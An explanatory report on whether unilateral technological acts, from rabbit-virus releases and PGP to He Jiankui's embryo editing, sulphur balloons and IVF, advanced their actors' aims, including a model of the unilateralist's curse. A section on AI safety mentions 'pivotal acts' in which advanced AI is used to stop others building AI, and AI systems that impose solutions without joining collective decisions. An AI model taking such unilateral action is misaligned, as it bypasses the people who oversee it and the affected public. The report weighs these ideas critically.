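# Whether unilateral technological acts advanced or set back their actors' own goals

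## What counts as a unilateral technological act, and what its actors wanted

A unilateral technological act is the use or release of a technology by one actor without the agreement of the authorities or peers who claim a say in it. The actor can be a person, a company, a village, or a few farmers who were never publicly identified. Examples include editing human embryos, releasing viruses to kill rabbits, launching sulphur-carrying balloons towards the stratosphere, and giving away encryption software when the United States controlled its export under the same rules as arms. People mostly argue about whether such acts were right, which is a separate question from whether they brought the actors closer to what they wanted. On the second question, some think that acting alone usually sets a cause back, while others think that it often wins acceptance.

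The definition depends on others having claimed a say in the decision, whether or not their claim was justified. New Zealand's Ministry of Agriculture had the legal power to refuse a rabbit virus, and in 1997 it did. Nobody had comparable power over a weather balloon holding a few grams of sulphur dioxide. In that case, the people claiming a say were researchers and policy specialists, most of whom had held back from even small outdoor experiments while these were still being debated. The entrepreneur Luke Iseman launched two such balloons in 2022 "without disclosing his plans or asking anyone's permission", according to MIT Technology Review's *The flawed logic of rushing out extreme climate interventions* (2023).

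*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) defines a related concept, the unilateralist situation, in which each member of a group can undertake or spoil an initiative whatever the others do. This definition extends beyond technology to include vetoes at the UN Security Council and a team member giving away a surprise party. The paper's model is narrower because it assumes that every agent acts for the common good. Its main result, the unilateralist's curse, is that a harmful act happens too often when any one of several such agents can do it alone. Real actors have more mixed motives; Iseman, for example, was soon offering "cooling credits" at $10 each.

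### Lawbreaking, invention and whistleblowing

Many unilateral acts break the law, but some do not. Legal Planet's *A Dangerous Disruption* (2023) concluded that Iseman's balloon launches had probably broken no laws. In the United States, a hobbyist can launch an individual weather balloon without a permit if the payload is small and the balloon stays away from busy airspace, and existing environmental controls do not cover a few grams of gas. The essay warned instead about the precedent the launches set. In other cases, legality is disputed. Russ George, chief scientist of a 2012 project to fertilise the Pacific with iron, said in Scientific American's *Pacific Ocean Hacker Speaks Out* that a formal legal opinion had cleared the project. Critics cited by Temple (2022) in MIT Technology Review say that it violated international restrictions.

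In the acts this report covers, one actor's decision is enough to change the situation of others, physically or by example. Using a machine to break a law does not meet that test on its own. Technology Liberation Front's *Evasive Entrepreneurialism and Technological Civil Disobedience* (2018) uses "technological civil disobedience" for any technology-aided refusal to obey rules that people find offensive, confusing, expensive or merely annoying. That includes many people who fly drones or use sharing platforms for their own convenience, and hardly any of them changes much for anybody else.

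Ordinary invention is different because nobody has claimed a say in it beforehand. A unilateral act need not involve new technology. Australia already had both rabbit viruses when they reached France and New Zealand, and those two releases were unilateral because they lacked consent. *The Rabbit Calicivirus Disease (RCD) Saga* (1998), an official review by the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment, provides a close comparison from New Zealand. In January 1996 the ministry approved the import of a beetle to control heather, after 32 submissions on the application. About eighteen months later, somebody brought in the rabbit virus without approval.

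A whistleblower is a member of an organisation who discloses evidence of its wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, and leaves the remedy to others. Whistleblowing is harder to distinguish from a unilateral technological act when the technology consists of information. In the late 1970s, staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* worked out how the hydrogen bomb functions and published their account, arguing that secrecy kept nuclear policy in the hands of a security elite. The publication counts as a unilateral act because the staff were outsiders and released a working principle rather than proof of misconduct. Publishing encryption source code also counts, because the code is more or less the whole technology.

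### The cases

Four groups of cases supply most of the evidence.

In June 1952 Paul-Félix Armand-Delille, a retired French physician, infected two wild rabbits with the myxoma virus on his estate at Maillebois. According to the virological review *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*, he wanted to control the rabbits on his own property. In mid-1997 one or more unidentified people smuggled rabbit calicivirus into New Zealand, where farmers were by then paying the full cost of rabbit control and wanted something cheaper than poison.

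Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released an encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) for free in June 1991. A Senate bill then before Congress contained a non-binding resolution in favour of "trap doors" through which the government could read encrypted messages. In *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, a statement for a later lawsuit, Zimmermann said he wanted the American public to have cryptography "before it became illegal to use it".

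He Jiankui, a researcher and entrepreneur in Shenzhen, altered human embryos with the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 and disclosed in November 2018 that the first children had been born from such embryos. The fathers had HIV, and according to the ethical study *Making sense of it all*, he wanted to give the children inherent resistance to the virus.

The last group concerns the climate. In July 2012 the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation, a venture of the village of Old Massett in British Columbia, put about 120 tonnes of iron into the north-eastern Pacific. According to Scientific American's *Can Controversial Ocean Iron Fertilization Save Salmon?*, the iron was meant to feed plankton, which would feed salmon, with ocean data and possibly carbon dioxide removal as secondary aims. Iseman launched his two balloons from Baja California in April 2022, some months before he incorporated his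 company, Make Sunsets. He told Temple that the venture was partly business and partly provocation.

### Three levels of goal

In each of these cases the actors wanted several things at once, so whether the act worked depends on which aim is being judged. The direct aim is the physical or technical result, such as fewer rabbits or encryption in public hands. The legal aim is the permission or change of law the actor hoped to bring about. The wider cause is the larger purpose behind both, such as preventing inherited disease or limiting climate change.

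| Case | Direct aim | Legal aim | Wider cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myxoma virus, France, 1952 | Fewer rabbits on one estate | None known | None known |
| Rabbit calicivirus, New Zealand, 1997 | Fewer rabbits at lower cost | Lawful use of the virus (inferred) | Farms that could pay their way (inferred) |
| Pretty Good Privacy, 1991 | Encryption in public hands | No ban on private encryption | Privacy, and protection from repressive governments |
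| Edited embryos, China, 2018 | Children resistant to HIV | Acceptance of embryo editing (probable) | Relief for families with heritable disease |
| Iron in the Pacific, 2012 | A plankton bloom and more salmon | None declared | A living for the village, less carbon dioxide |
| Sulphur balloons, 2022 | Sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere | Wider debate and freer field experiments | Limiting climate change |

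Some of these entries are more certain than others. The New Zealand smugglers left no manifesto, so we have to infer their aims from the circumstances of the farmers who stood to gain. Armand-Delille seems to have had no aim beyond his own land, and he believed the enclosed estate would contain the virus. Since he never set out to change a law, it would be odd to count not changing one as a failure.

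Actors differed in how openly they held legal aims. The most open are those that Technology Liberation Front, borrowing from the scholars Pollman and Barry, calls "regulatory entrepreneurs", who work in a legal grey area or break the law until they can change it. Their ideal result is retroactive legalisation, in which the law changes to permit something already done illegally. He Jiankui was vaguer about his aims. In interviews with the Associated Press, carried by the Taipei Times (2018), he spoke of a responsibility to "make it an example" and added that "Society will decide what to do next." That sounds like a bid for acceptance, though not a demand for it.

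Actors also do not always declare their real aims. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2021) wrote that he had wanted PGP to spread all over the world, above all to people who needed protection from their own governments. He could not say so in the 1990s because he was under criminal investigation over the program's spread abroad, and the admission would have helped a prosecutor prove intent. He Jiankui, by contrast, may have declared aims he did not hold. In 2018 he and his co-authors published five principles for editing embryos, beginning with mercy for families affected by heritable disease. *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy*, a study of advocacy on genome editing, finds it hard to read them as anything but an attempt to rationalise the experiment after the fact. The suspicion is reasonable, since the experiment sought resistance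 to HIV, which does nothing for a family with an inherited disease. Still, even if the wider cause was partly a pose, he invited others to judge him by it, and many other people held it sincerely.

Iseman stated different aims to different audiences. In an e-mail discussion, he described the first flights as a demonstration, mainly to himself, that he could launch balloons with some sulphur dioxide in them. He told Temple that he wanted to drive the public debate and create as much cooling as he responsibly could. The demonstration could hardly fail, since he was the main person it had to convince, so the larger aims are more useful for judging whether he succeeded.

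Whether an act achieved its goals is a separate question from what happened to the actor, who can go to prison for a complete success or make money from a complete failure. The two are easy to confuse because several of these people had a personal stake. Iseman's company raised $750,000, and the iron project hoped to earn saleable carbon credits. Zimmermann, by contrast, put aside his half-formed plans to build a business around his software, according to Brookings' *How Joe Biden Accidentally Helped Us All E-Mail in Private*. Rewards and punishments count toward the score only if they advance or set back the goals themselves, for instance when a prosecution frightens off other people or wins the cause new supporters.

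An older episode makes the difference between levels plain. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, had a dozen or two European rabbits brought from England to Australia, where there were virtually none in the wild. He reportedly expected "a touch of home, in addition to a spot of hunting". Bostrom and colleagues use the story as an example of unilateral action that clearly turned out badly. On the direct aim, though, Austin succeeded beyond anything he could have wanted: there were rabbits to hunt. As a grazier he also needed pasture, and the descendants of those rabbits destroyed large swathes of farmland. (He seems to have had nobody to ask, which puts him at the edge of the definition.)

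### The counterfactual and the date

Any verdict depends on what would probably have happened if the actor had not acted. In New Zealand, the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment judged the illegal import of the rabbit virus to have been "highly probable". Farmers had watched the government pay for six years of research on it. The virus had escaped from an Australian quarantine station in October 1995 and was cutting rabbit numbers on the mainland. Provincial airports with rudimentary biosecurity had also begun to take flights from Australia. If the smugglers had not brought the virus in, someone else might well have done so, in which case the smugglers changed the date of its arrival more than the outcome.

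The virus could also conceivably have been imported lawfully. In refusing it, the ministry cited poor understanding of how the disease spreads, uncertain effectiveness and an inadequate management plan, rather than danger to people or other species. A second application might have met those objections. If so, the smugglers only got the virus some years earlier.

PGP raises the same difficulty, because the resolution that alarmed Zimmermann never became law and private encryption might have stayed legal in America without him. Zimmermann credits PGP with having "ignited the decade of the Crypto Wars", the long dispute over public access to strong encryption. He may be right, but the claim needs independent support.

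Attributing harm to an act takes as much care as attributing benefit. Backlash means bans, prosecutions, lost funding or lost trust that follow an act and would not have come without it. The second condition is hard to establish. Legal Planet described research on stratospheric aerosols as nearly blocked before Iseman was known, and a planned Harvard balloon experiment had already been delayed repeatedly, so another delay after his launches would prove little by itself. Spillover is backlash or benefit that falls on other people working for the same cause. At the time, Legal Planet thought the launches might galvanise researchers and policymakers, or might provoke public hostility that set back serious research along with the unserious.

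Whether an act looks successful also depends on when someone judges it. Dead rabbits or copies of a program can be seen within weeks, but a change in the law can take years, and progress against inherited disease or global warming takes decades. A verdict on the wider cause will therefore often be provisional long after the direct aim is settled. Austin's act would have looked like a plain success in 1860. In 2016, Bostrom and colleagues still thought it was perhaps too soon to say whether *The Progressive* had been wrong to publish in the 1970s.

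They were just as cautious about the physicist Joseph Rotblat's decision in 1939 to tell colleagues that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction. He had at first resolved to tell no one, but he changed his mind when war broke out because he feared a German bomb, and so set off the British bomb project. Within a few years he came to judge that decision differently. He left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the weapon, after concluding that he had overrated the German threat and underrated the chance that the United States would use a bomb offensively.

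### Why people concerned with AI safety ask

People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, have a practical reason to want the answer. Many of them think the danger is grave and that governments and companies are responding too slowly, much as Iseman thought about the climate. Some could act without anyone's agreement, by publishing what a company wants kept secret, by obstructing its work or, at the extreme, by carrying out a pivotal act. This is a single decisive act, usually done with advanced AI, that stops others from building dangerous AI. People in AI safety are also numerous, mostly well-meaning and often in disagreement, which is the situation the unilateralist's curse describes. Unlike the farmers in the rabbit cases, who have little further need of the ministry's goodwill once they have a self-spreading virus, people who want AI laws or an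 agreement between rival developers need the cooperation of those a unilateral act would bypass, and so do colleagues who had no part in the act.

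## The case that acting alone usually sets a cause back

People who expect unilateral acts to backfire have a statistical argument and a political one. The statistical argument is that when many people could do the same thing and nearly all of them hold back, the person who goes ahead has probably misjudged it. The political argument is about how opponents, regulators and allies react to being ignored.

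### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom and colleagues set out the statistical argument in a simple model. Each of N actors can carry out the same initiative, whose true value V* is positive if it would do good on balance and negative if it would do harm. Each actor has only an estimate of that value, V* + d, where d is a random error, independent of everybody else's and as likely to be too low as too high. An actor goes ahead if its estimate is above zero, and the initiative happens if at least one actor goes ahead.

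Suppose V* is negative. An actor then goes ahead by mistake whenever V* + d > 0, which means whenever d > −V*. Write F(x) for the chance that an error is no larger than x. The chance that a given actor makes the mistake is

p = 1 − F(−V*).

Each actor holds back with probability 1 − p. Since the errors are independent, all N hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance that at least one goes ahead is

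P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Now let the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and let V* = −1, so that the harm is about as large as a typical error. An actor makes the mistake if d is above 1, which gives p ≈ 0.16. One actor alone would usually get this right. With five actors, P = 1 − 0.84^5 ≈ 0.58. The harmful initiative will probably happen, although each of the five has an 84% chance of judging it correctly and all of them mean well. The same formula gives the chance of a mistaken act for other values and other numbers of actors:

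| True value V* | 1 actor | 5 actors | 20 actors | 100 actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 84% | over 99% | over 99% |
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 97% | over 99% |
| −2 | 2% | 11% | 37% | 90% |

The bottom row is much of the reason people who study biological risks are interested in the curse. Almost any competent scientist would recognise an initiative at −2 as a bad idea, but if a hundred scientists are able to pursue it, one of them probably will. Gregory Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether this had already happened when one team synthesised horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus.

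A good initiative is rarely lost when any one actor can proceed alone. If V* = +1, all five actors would have to underrate it enough to reject it, and the chance of that is about 1 in 10,000. If any one party can veto, the risk falls on good initiatives instead, which fail too often because the most pessimistic estimate decides.

The model adapts the winner's curse, a problem in auctions in which the winning bidder tends to be whoever has most overestimated the item's value. The highest of five independent estimates exceeds the truth by about 1.16 standard deviations on average. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) takes that figure from the decision analysts Smith and Winkler, who were studying a single person choosing the option that looks best among several. That person should expect disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate tends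 to be an overestimate.

Whoever acts alone should expect the same disappointment, and in the example above it is larger. When V* = −1, an actor goes ahead only if it overrates the initiative by more than 1. In the cases where somebody does act, the most optimistic actor has overrated the initiative by about 1.6 on average, so it expects a gain of about 0.6 and gets a loss of 1.

The calculation so far gives the chance that a harmful initiative goes ahead, not the chance that an initiative undertaken alone is harmful. The second chance depends on how common good initiatives are. Suppose that true values also follow a normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as Bostrom and colleagues assume when they work out how cautious actors should be. If exactly one of five actors then thinks an initiative worth doing, the chance that it is harmful is 57 in 64, or about 89%. This is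 the strongest statistical support I know of for the word "usually", but it assumes that the other four actors considered the idea and rejected it on its merits.

### From the common good to the actor's own goals

An act can be bad for everybody else and still give the actor what the actor wanted, so a model of the common good does not settle whether unilateral acts defeat their own purposes. The model is easiest to apply to that question when the people holding back share the actor's goal, because V* can then stand for the value of the act to their common cause. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* gives the example of ten organisations that all want to prevent the mistreatment of AI systems with morally significant mental states. In tricky cases, each has a 90% chance of judging correctly whether a step would help. Nine conclude that it is too early to make the subject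 a matter of national politics, but the tenth goes ahead. The chance that at least one of the ten makes this mistake is about 65%. The tenth organisation damages its own cause even though it shares the others' aims and is no more prone to error.

An act's value to a cause depends partly on its direct result and partly on how other people receive it. Actors can often test the direct result beforehand, as Zimmermann could by running his program and Iseman could by checking whether a balloon would rise. The reaction of legislators, journalists and colleagues is much harder to foresee. When an estimate is a sum of several guesses, most of an extreme error tends to come from the most uncertain guess. So the person whose estimate is high enough to act on is likely to be the one who most overrates how the act will be received.

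This last step is plausible but unproven, since someone could also act because they overrate the direct benefit. If it is right, unilateral actors should often achieve their direct aim but do badly on the legal aim and the wider cause.

Ordinary human failings make matters worse. People tend to favour their own ideas, as the essay on digital minds points out, and those with a taste for risk act sooner than others. Actors with less reliable judgement will more often go ahead when others would not, and they may also carry out the plan less well. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the model's paper, separates such biases from the curse. A sufficiently optimistic person would make the mistake even if nobody else could act, whereas the curse arises even among people whose errors are not biased towards optimism or pessimism.

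### Talking, adjusting and deferring

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors in a unilateralist situation should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They describe three ways to do this.

The simplest option is to share evidence and reasoning with the others before deciding. This may produce agreement, and the would-be actor at least learns why nobody else has gone ahead. But the actors may not know who the others are, and people often still disagree after a full discussion. Sometimes the information itself is dangerous, so consulting widely would amount to carrying out the act.

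An actor who cannot consult anyone can still adjust their estimate of an initiative's value. One person's decision changes the outcome only if everybody else holds back, so the actor can estimate what the initiative would be worth in that case. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the game theory of the problem, works this out for actors who each form a favourable or an unfavourable impression. If there are five actors whose impressions are right 75% of the time, and one has a favourable impression while the other four hold back because theirs are unfavourable, the odds are 27 to 1 that the initiative is bad. The calculation requires only a rough idea of how many other actors there are and how they decide.

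In the original model, actors adjust by raising the threshold their estimate must exceed before they act. A single actor should go ahead on any estimate above zero. The best threshold is 0.54 with two actors and 1, a whole standard deviation, with four. For an initiative with V* = −1 and four actors, raising the threshold from zero to 1 cuts the chance of a mistaken act from about 50% to about 9%. It also raises the chance that an initiative with V* = +1 fails to happen from almost zero to about 6%.

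If all actors stay silent because they think it safest, whatever their private views, their silence carries no information, and each again has reason to trust their own judgement. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* resolves this by having actors go ahead on a favourable impression only some of the time. With fifteen actors who are each right 75% of the time, and mistakes in either direction equally bad, each actor with a favourable impression should go ahead with a probability of about 15%. Such a group still makes many mistakes, and a vote works better. Five actors with 75% accuracy reach the wrong majority verdict about 10% of the time, whereas if each follows their own impression, a harmful initiative goes ahead 76% of the time.

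Most people do not seem to allow for the possibility that others know more unless they are prompted. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers and judges. Participants would often impose an outcome on the group when it looked only slightly better than the alternative.

In one of these experiments, a group had to choose between two boxes, one of which held a prize, and any single member could force the choice of box B. Each member got a private hint with a stated reliability. Kunal Baldava fitted simple curves to the results in *Unilateralist*, a 2025 computer simulation of this game. By that fit, people playing for a cent wanted about 76% confidence before acting in a group of three and about 77% in a group of fifty. The best threshold rises from about 75% to about 97%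 between those group sizes. People were therefore about as cautious as they should be in a very small group, but hardly more cautious in a large one. Economists call players "cursed" when they neglect what other people's choices reveal about the facts. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) describes such a player as someone who treats a question with a shared answer as if it were a matter of private taste.

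Lewis and colleagues also found, however, that people dislike being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and that some declined to act even when acting looked worthwhile. The urge to act usually outweighed this reluctance, but the reluctance reduced excess action when only a few people could impose the outcome and they knew the stakes were high. These conditions fit a head of state considering geoengineering better than they fit thousands of programmers.

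The remaining remedy is to keep disagreeing but defer in action, or in the paper's slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought". Actors can follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or imagine the result of such a vote and follow it. Even a rule that only the tallest person may decide would remove the bias, because height is unrelated to optimism, but nobody would accept it.

Deciding who votes is harder, because people who judged an idea to be bad will not have built the means to carry it out, so a poll of those able to act would overrepresent enthusiasts. Deferring to national law has a similar weakness when an act crosses borders, because the most permissive country then decides for everybody.

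### How far the model holds

Stuart Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument as correct and asks how often it matters in practice. He answers that societies already have many ways of coping with overconfident people. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria molecule with possible side effects should pass it on, because later stages of drug development are designed to catch such problems. Markets depend on entrepreneurs pursuing ideas that most people think are worthless, even though most people are usually right. Armstrong also thought it very unlikely that a single city would start a geoengineering project of global consequence over the world's objections, since countries settle such matters through long and tedious negotiation.

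He expects the curse to cause problems where these protections are missing, and names three such areas: small chances of extreme harm, activities that governments regulate badly, and new technologies that they do not yet regulate at all. His example of poor regulation is leaded petrol, because governments in the 1920s had little capacity to catch a pollutant. He places future AI in all three.

This is a good reply as far as the common good is concerned, but the actor's cause may still suffer when society protects itself by rejecting a bad initiative at a later stage. Armstrong similarly remarks that it is good that entrepreneurs try, even though each will probably fail. Society's protections also work only on initiatives that go through them. New Zealand had a working procedure for judging the rabbit virus, and the smugglers went around it.

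The assumption of independent errors is more vulnerable. People in the same field read the same papers and talk to one another, so they tend to be wrong together. In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, which Ben-Haim reproduces, two estimates are each as likely to be too high as too low. If they are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one is too high. If they always err together, the chance is only 50%. Five actors who always make the same error are no more dangerous than one, so the 58% in the worked case falls back to 16%. Shared errors also make the remedies less useful, because agreement among colleagues is then weak evidence and a vote repeats the mistake.

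People can also hold back for reasons other than having judged the act a mistake. A farmer might think a smuggled virus an excellent idea but fear prosecution. Others may lack the money or may not have thought of it. Aaron Scher's essay *The Unilateralist's Curse, An Explanation* observes that social pressure already discourages people from acting alone in many settings. Where that pressure is strong, the person who finally acts may be bolder than the others rather than more mistaken, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that many advances now widely admired began with people who defied their contemporaries. The 89% figure is therefore close to an upper limit, and the true proportion will be lower wherever people held back for reasons unrelated to the act's merits.

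Finally, the model assumes that the actors share the same values. Scher imagines four AI developers who agree that deploying a powerful system has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise make life far better. Three decline because they regard extinction as incomparably bad. The fourth goes ahead because it counts only people now alive. It has made no factual error, so the curse gives it no reason to expect disappointment by its own standards.

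The ministry that refused the New Zealand farmers cheap rabbit control had different responsibilities from theirs, and the American officials who wanted access to encrypted messages did not share Zimmermann's aims. Opposition from the ministry and the officials was therefore poor evidence that the acts would fail by the actors' own standards. By contrast, many of the researchers who had held back from outdoor experiments shared Iseman's aim of limiting climate change, and some had thought about stratospheric sulphur for much longer than he had. Under the model, an actor should take that kind of restraint seriously as evidence.

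### Backlash

The political argument applies even when the actor is right about the technology. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that people may find a solution unacceptable because one party imposed it, even if that party predicted its effects correctly. The paper is about AI systems that optimise without taking part in collective decisions, but the point applies equally to a person acting alone. Others may oppose an act because they had no say in it, and their opposition is then one of its effects.

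An open breach gives a technology's critics a symbol, because they can point to an event, and usually a named person, rather than argue from what might happen. Before the breach, supporters could answer that responsible people would never allow it. Kyle Orwig, a reproductive scientist working on male infertility, had no connection with He Jiankui's experiment. Within days of He's announcement, he said that "alarmists" who had predicted irresponsible behaviour "now have ammunition" (Neergaard 2018, *Fear that uproar over gene-edited babies could block science*).

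Regulators also come under pressure to act fast. When somebody publicly ignores a rule, it looks meaningless until the authorities respond, and a ban is quicker to write than rules that separate reckless uses from careful ones. China ordered He's team to stop work the same week he made his claim. Stopping that team was an obvious step, but researchers feared wider restrictions. Shoukhrat Mitalipov, who was studying embryo repair only in the laboratory, told Neergaard that the field would probably be "thrown back for decades" by new limits.

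Allies have reason to distance themselves from the actor, because they depend on licences, grants and public trust, which they could lose if people think the actor is typical of them. Orwig described the task as persuading the public that this was "one bad apple". Their condemnation may be sincere as well as prudent, but either way the cause's most respectable members will no longer help with whatever the actor does next. They may also become more cautious in their own work, to show that they are different.

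The actor suffers only part of this harm. If a regulator closes a whole field, the loss falls mostly on colleagues who followed the rules, and an actor who thinks mainly about personal risk will underestimate it. Even someone willing to go to prison for a cause may not have considered how much the act will harm that cause. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, has argued that plans can also do harm, because an AI company that intended a pivotal act would give others reason to distrust it before it did anything.

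Orwig's and Mitalipov's remarks are better evidence of the political reaction researchers expected than of the one that followed, since both men spoke in the first week and had an interest in separating their work from He's. There was public goodwill to lose, because about seven in ten Americans approved of changing an unborn baby's DNA to treat a serious disease in a Pew survey that Neergaard cites from the summer before the announcement. But support dropped sharply when the question mentioned research on embryos, so it was already fragile.

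Each of these reactions can also help the actor. A prosecution can give a movement a hero, and a regulator may find it easier to license something that has already been done than to forbid it. An extreme act might also make moderate colleagues look more reasonable, an effect social scientists have tested for in experiments on radical tactics. Backlash is most likely to do lasting damage when the public can easily confuse the actor with others in the field and the cause still needs official permission. Embryo editing met both conditions in 2018, while the rabbit virus smuggled into New Zealand met neither. Opponents could not name the smugglers, who had no law-abiding colleagues with whom they could be confused.

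## The case that acting alone often wins acceptance

In a 2020 essay, David Hornbein argued that in most fields the benefits of acting alone far outweigh the costs, and that a general rule against it would be another obstacle to progress. His best evidence comes from the paper that proposed such a rule. Bostrom and colleagues concede there that, judging by past experience, "it is not at all clear" that following their principle of conformity everywhere would have done more good than harm.

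One example is Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1971 leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret government study of the Vietnam War. Most people with clearance to read the study presumably thought that leaking it would be wrong. If Ellsberg had imagined them voting on the leak and obeyed the result, he would not have leaked it.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better, and that the imagined vote could also include outsiders, many of whom might have backed Ellsberg. Their most interesting reply accepts that unilateral acts may have done good overall. Scholars in the past were perhaps far too deferential for unrelated reasons, so a tendency to act too readily would have moved society closer to the right amount of independence. They doubt that this still holds in science, where prizes now go to originality. Hornbein thinks the old pressures to defer are still strong, including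 conformity, loyalty to friends, lost funding and missed promotions. Whether people are still too deferential probably differs from field to field.

Hornbein's examples are weak evidence about technology. Oskar Schindler rescued people from murder, Harriet Tubman rescued people from slavery, and Ellsberg was a whistleblower. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, distrusted a machine rather than releasing one when he judged in 1983 that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. Galileo used a telescope, but the Church objected to his doctrine. Ignaz Semmelweis came closest to a unilateral technological act in 1847, when he made the doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in chlorinated lime. The death rate among the mothers fell from about 18% in April to about 2% in June. He achieved his direct aim, but much of the medical profession still rejected his explanation when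 he died in 1865.

The view therefore needs better cases and an explanation of how acting without permission could lead to permission. The act could plausibly do this by showing that the technology works, creating users who will defend it, making a ban costly or pointless, or forcing a decision from an authority that has been delaying one.

### Showing that it works

Until someone tries a technology, people can only argue from forecasts, and nobody can refute the worst ones. Officials also have reason to wait, because they expect more blame for an accident they allowed than for a benefit that never appeared. A working example disproves the forecasts it contradicts, and anyone who still objects needs a different argument.

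In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, is the clearest case. The Cambridge physiologist Robert Edwards and the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe reported fertilising human eggs this way in 1969. In 1971 they asked Britain's Medical Research Council for long-term support, and the Council refused on ethical grounds. *Why the Medical Research Council refused Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe support* (2010), a study of the Council's archives, found that its advisers were more concerned about population growth than infertility. They regarded the procedure as an experiment on people rather than a treatment, and wanted tests on primates first because they feared fatal abnormalities. Edwards's frequent appearances in the press had also annoyed them.

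Edwards and Steptoe carried on with private money, including at least $95,000 from a Californian heiress, Lillian Lincoln Howell. Johnson (2011), in *Robert Edwards*, reports that for seven years Edwards and his colleague Jean Purdy made the twelve-hour round trip from Cambridge to Steptoe's hospital in Oldham. Elder and Johnson, in *The Oldham Notebooks*, counted at least 282 women, 495 treatment cycles and 112 attempted embryo transfers between 1969 and 1978. Louise Brown, the first baby, was born in July 1978, and a second healthy baby followed within months. The Council then "rapidly converted to enthusiastic support", according to the archival study.

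Two healthy births are a small sample, but they were enough to discredit the most extreme prediction. The biologist James Watson and others had said that monsters would be born, according to the Science Museum's *Bob Edwards and IVF*. If four in five IVF babies had serious abnormalities, the chance of two healthy births in a row would be 4%. If the figure were one in twenty, the chance would be about 90%, so the two births revealed almost nothing about a risk of that size. The Council changed its mind on evidence that made a catastrophe unlikely but left smaller dangers open. One sick child could have been just as persuasive against IVF, and the team could not have known beforehand which result it would get.

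IVF was also a mild form of defiance. The Council had refused to fund Edwards and Steptoe's work but had not banned it, and had earlier invited them to join its own research centre, an offer they declined. Because they defied only their peers' judgement, IVF is a weaker precedent than He Jiankui took it to be when he appealed to it.

IVF still served its pioneers' goals extremely well. Edwards had originally wanted to understand and prevent chromosomal disorders, and took up infertility after meeting Steptoe. In 1990 doctors reported the first pregnancies from embryos tested for inherited disease, and *Total IVF births soar to more than 13 million* (Lyne, 2025) gives an estimate of 13 to 17 million IVF births by 2024. But the Council refused the pioneers money again in 1981, and neither the health service nor Cambridge University would support a move from Oldham when Steptoe reached retirement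 age, so they had to build a private clinic.

Without them, IVF would probably have arrived somewhat later. Two groups in Melbourne had been working on it since the early 1970s, and one of them produced the world's third IVF baby in June 1980. But Johnson's *A short history of IVF* points out that Edwards's 1969 result had prompted the Melbourne work. The delay might therefore have been longer than the 1980 date suggests.

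A demonstration helps only if the actor can finish it. In 1973 Landrum Shettles, a gynaecologist at Columbia University in New York, tried IVF for a couple from Florida. Colleagues found out and stopped the attempt before he could show that it worked. This led to a long court case and a lot of bad publicity.

### Users who will defend it

Before a technology exists, the people it would help may not know they would benefit. Once they have it, they know what they would lose, and people usually fight harder to keep something than to get it. They can also find one another and tell officials how a ban would affect them.

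People with type 1 diabetes must adjust their insulin day and night. By the early 2010s many of them wore a glucose sensor and an insulin pump, but no product on sale in the United States used the sensor's readings to raise and lower the dose automatically. In 2013 a group of patients and parents adopted the slogan "We are not waiting". Dana Lewis, who has the disease, and Scott Leibrand had a homemade system adjusting her insulin by December 2014, with help from the programmer Ben West. They published the design in February 2015 as OpenAPS, an open-source "artificial pancreas". The system relied on a security flaw in some older pumps that let an outside computer send them commands.

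The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first commercial system of this kind, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in September 2016. Patients kept building their own, partly because they could adjust them more freely. The OpenAPS project knew of roughly 2,000 users by 2020, and broader estimates soon passed 10,000. The FDA regulates the sale and distribution of medical devices, but these patients mostly shared instructions that each user followed at home. In May 2019 the agency warned against unauthorised systems after one patient received an overdose that needed medical treatment, but it did not try to shut the movement down.

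Later evidence supported the patients. CREATE, a New Zealand trial with 97 participants, reported in 2022 that people using the open-source software spent 71% of their time in the target glucose range, against 55% in the comparison group. In January 2023 the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop, which was adapted from an app that patients had written for themselves. The application drew on a study of people already using the homemade version, so unauthorised use supplied some of the evidence for the clearance.

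The movement plausibly succeeded on both its direct and its legal aim, by giving thousands of people earlier or better treatment and by getting patients' own software through a regulator that might otherwise have reviewed only company designs. It can't take credit for automated insulin itself, because companies and charities had been working on that for years, and Medtronic won approval too soon after OpenAPS appeared for OpenAPS to have contributed much.

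An obvious reply is that these patients were willing users and did little visible harm to anyone else. A faulty dose injures the person who chose to run the software. Women came to Oldham because they wanted children, and although the children could not consent, the first ones were healthy. Officials can easily forgive such acts. Someone who puts sulphur into the stratosphere has no willing users. The people living underneath never agreed to it, and few of them would notice a benefit they could defend.

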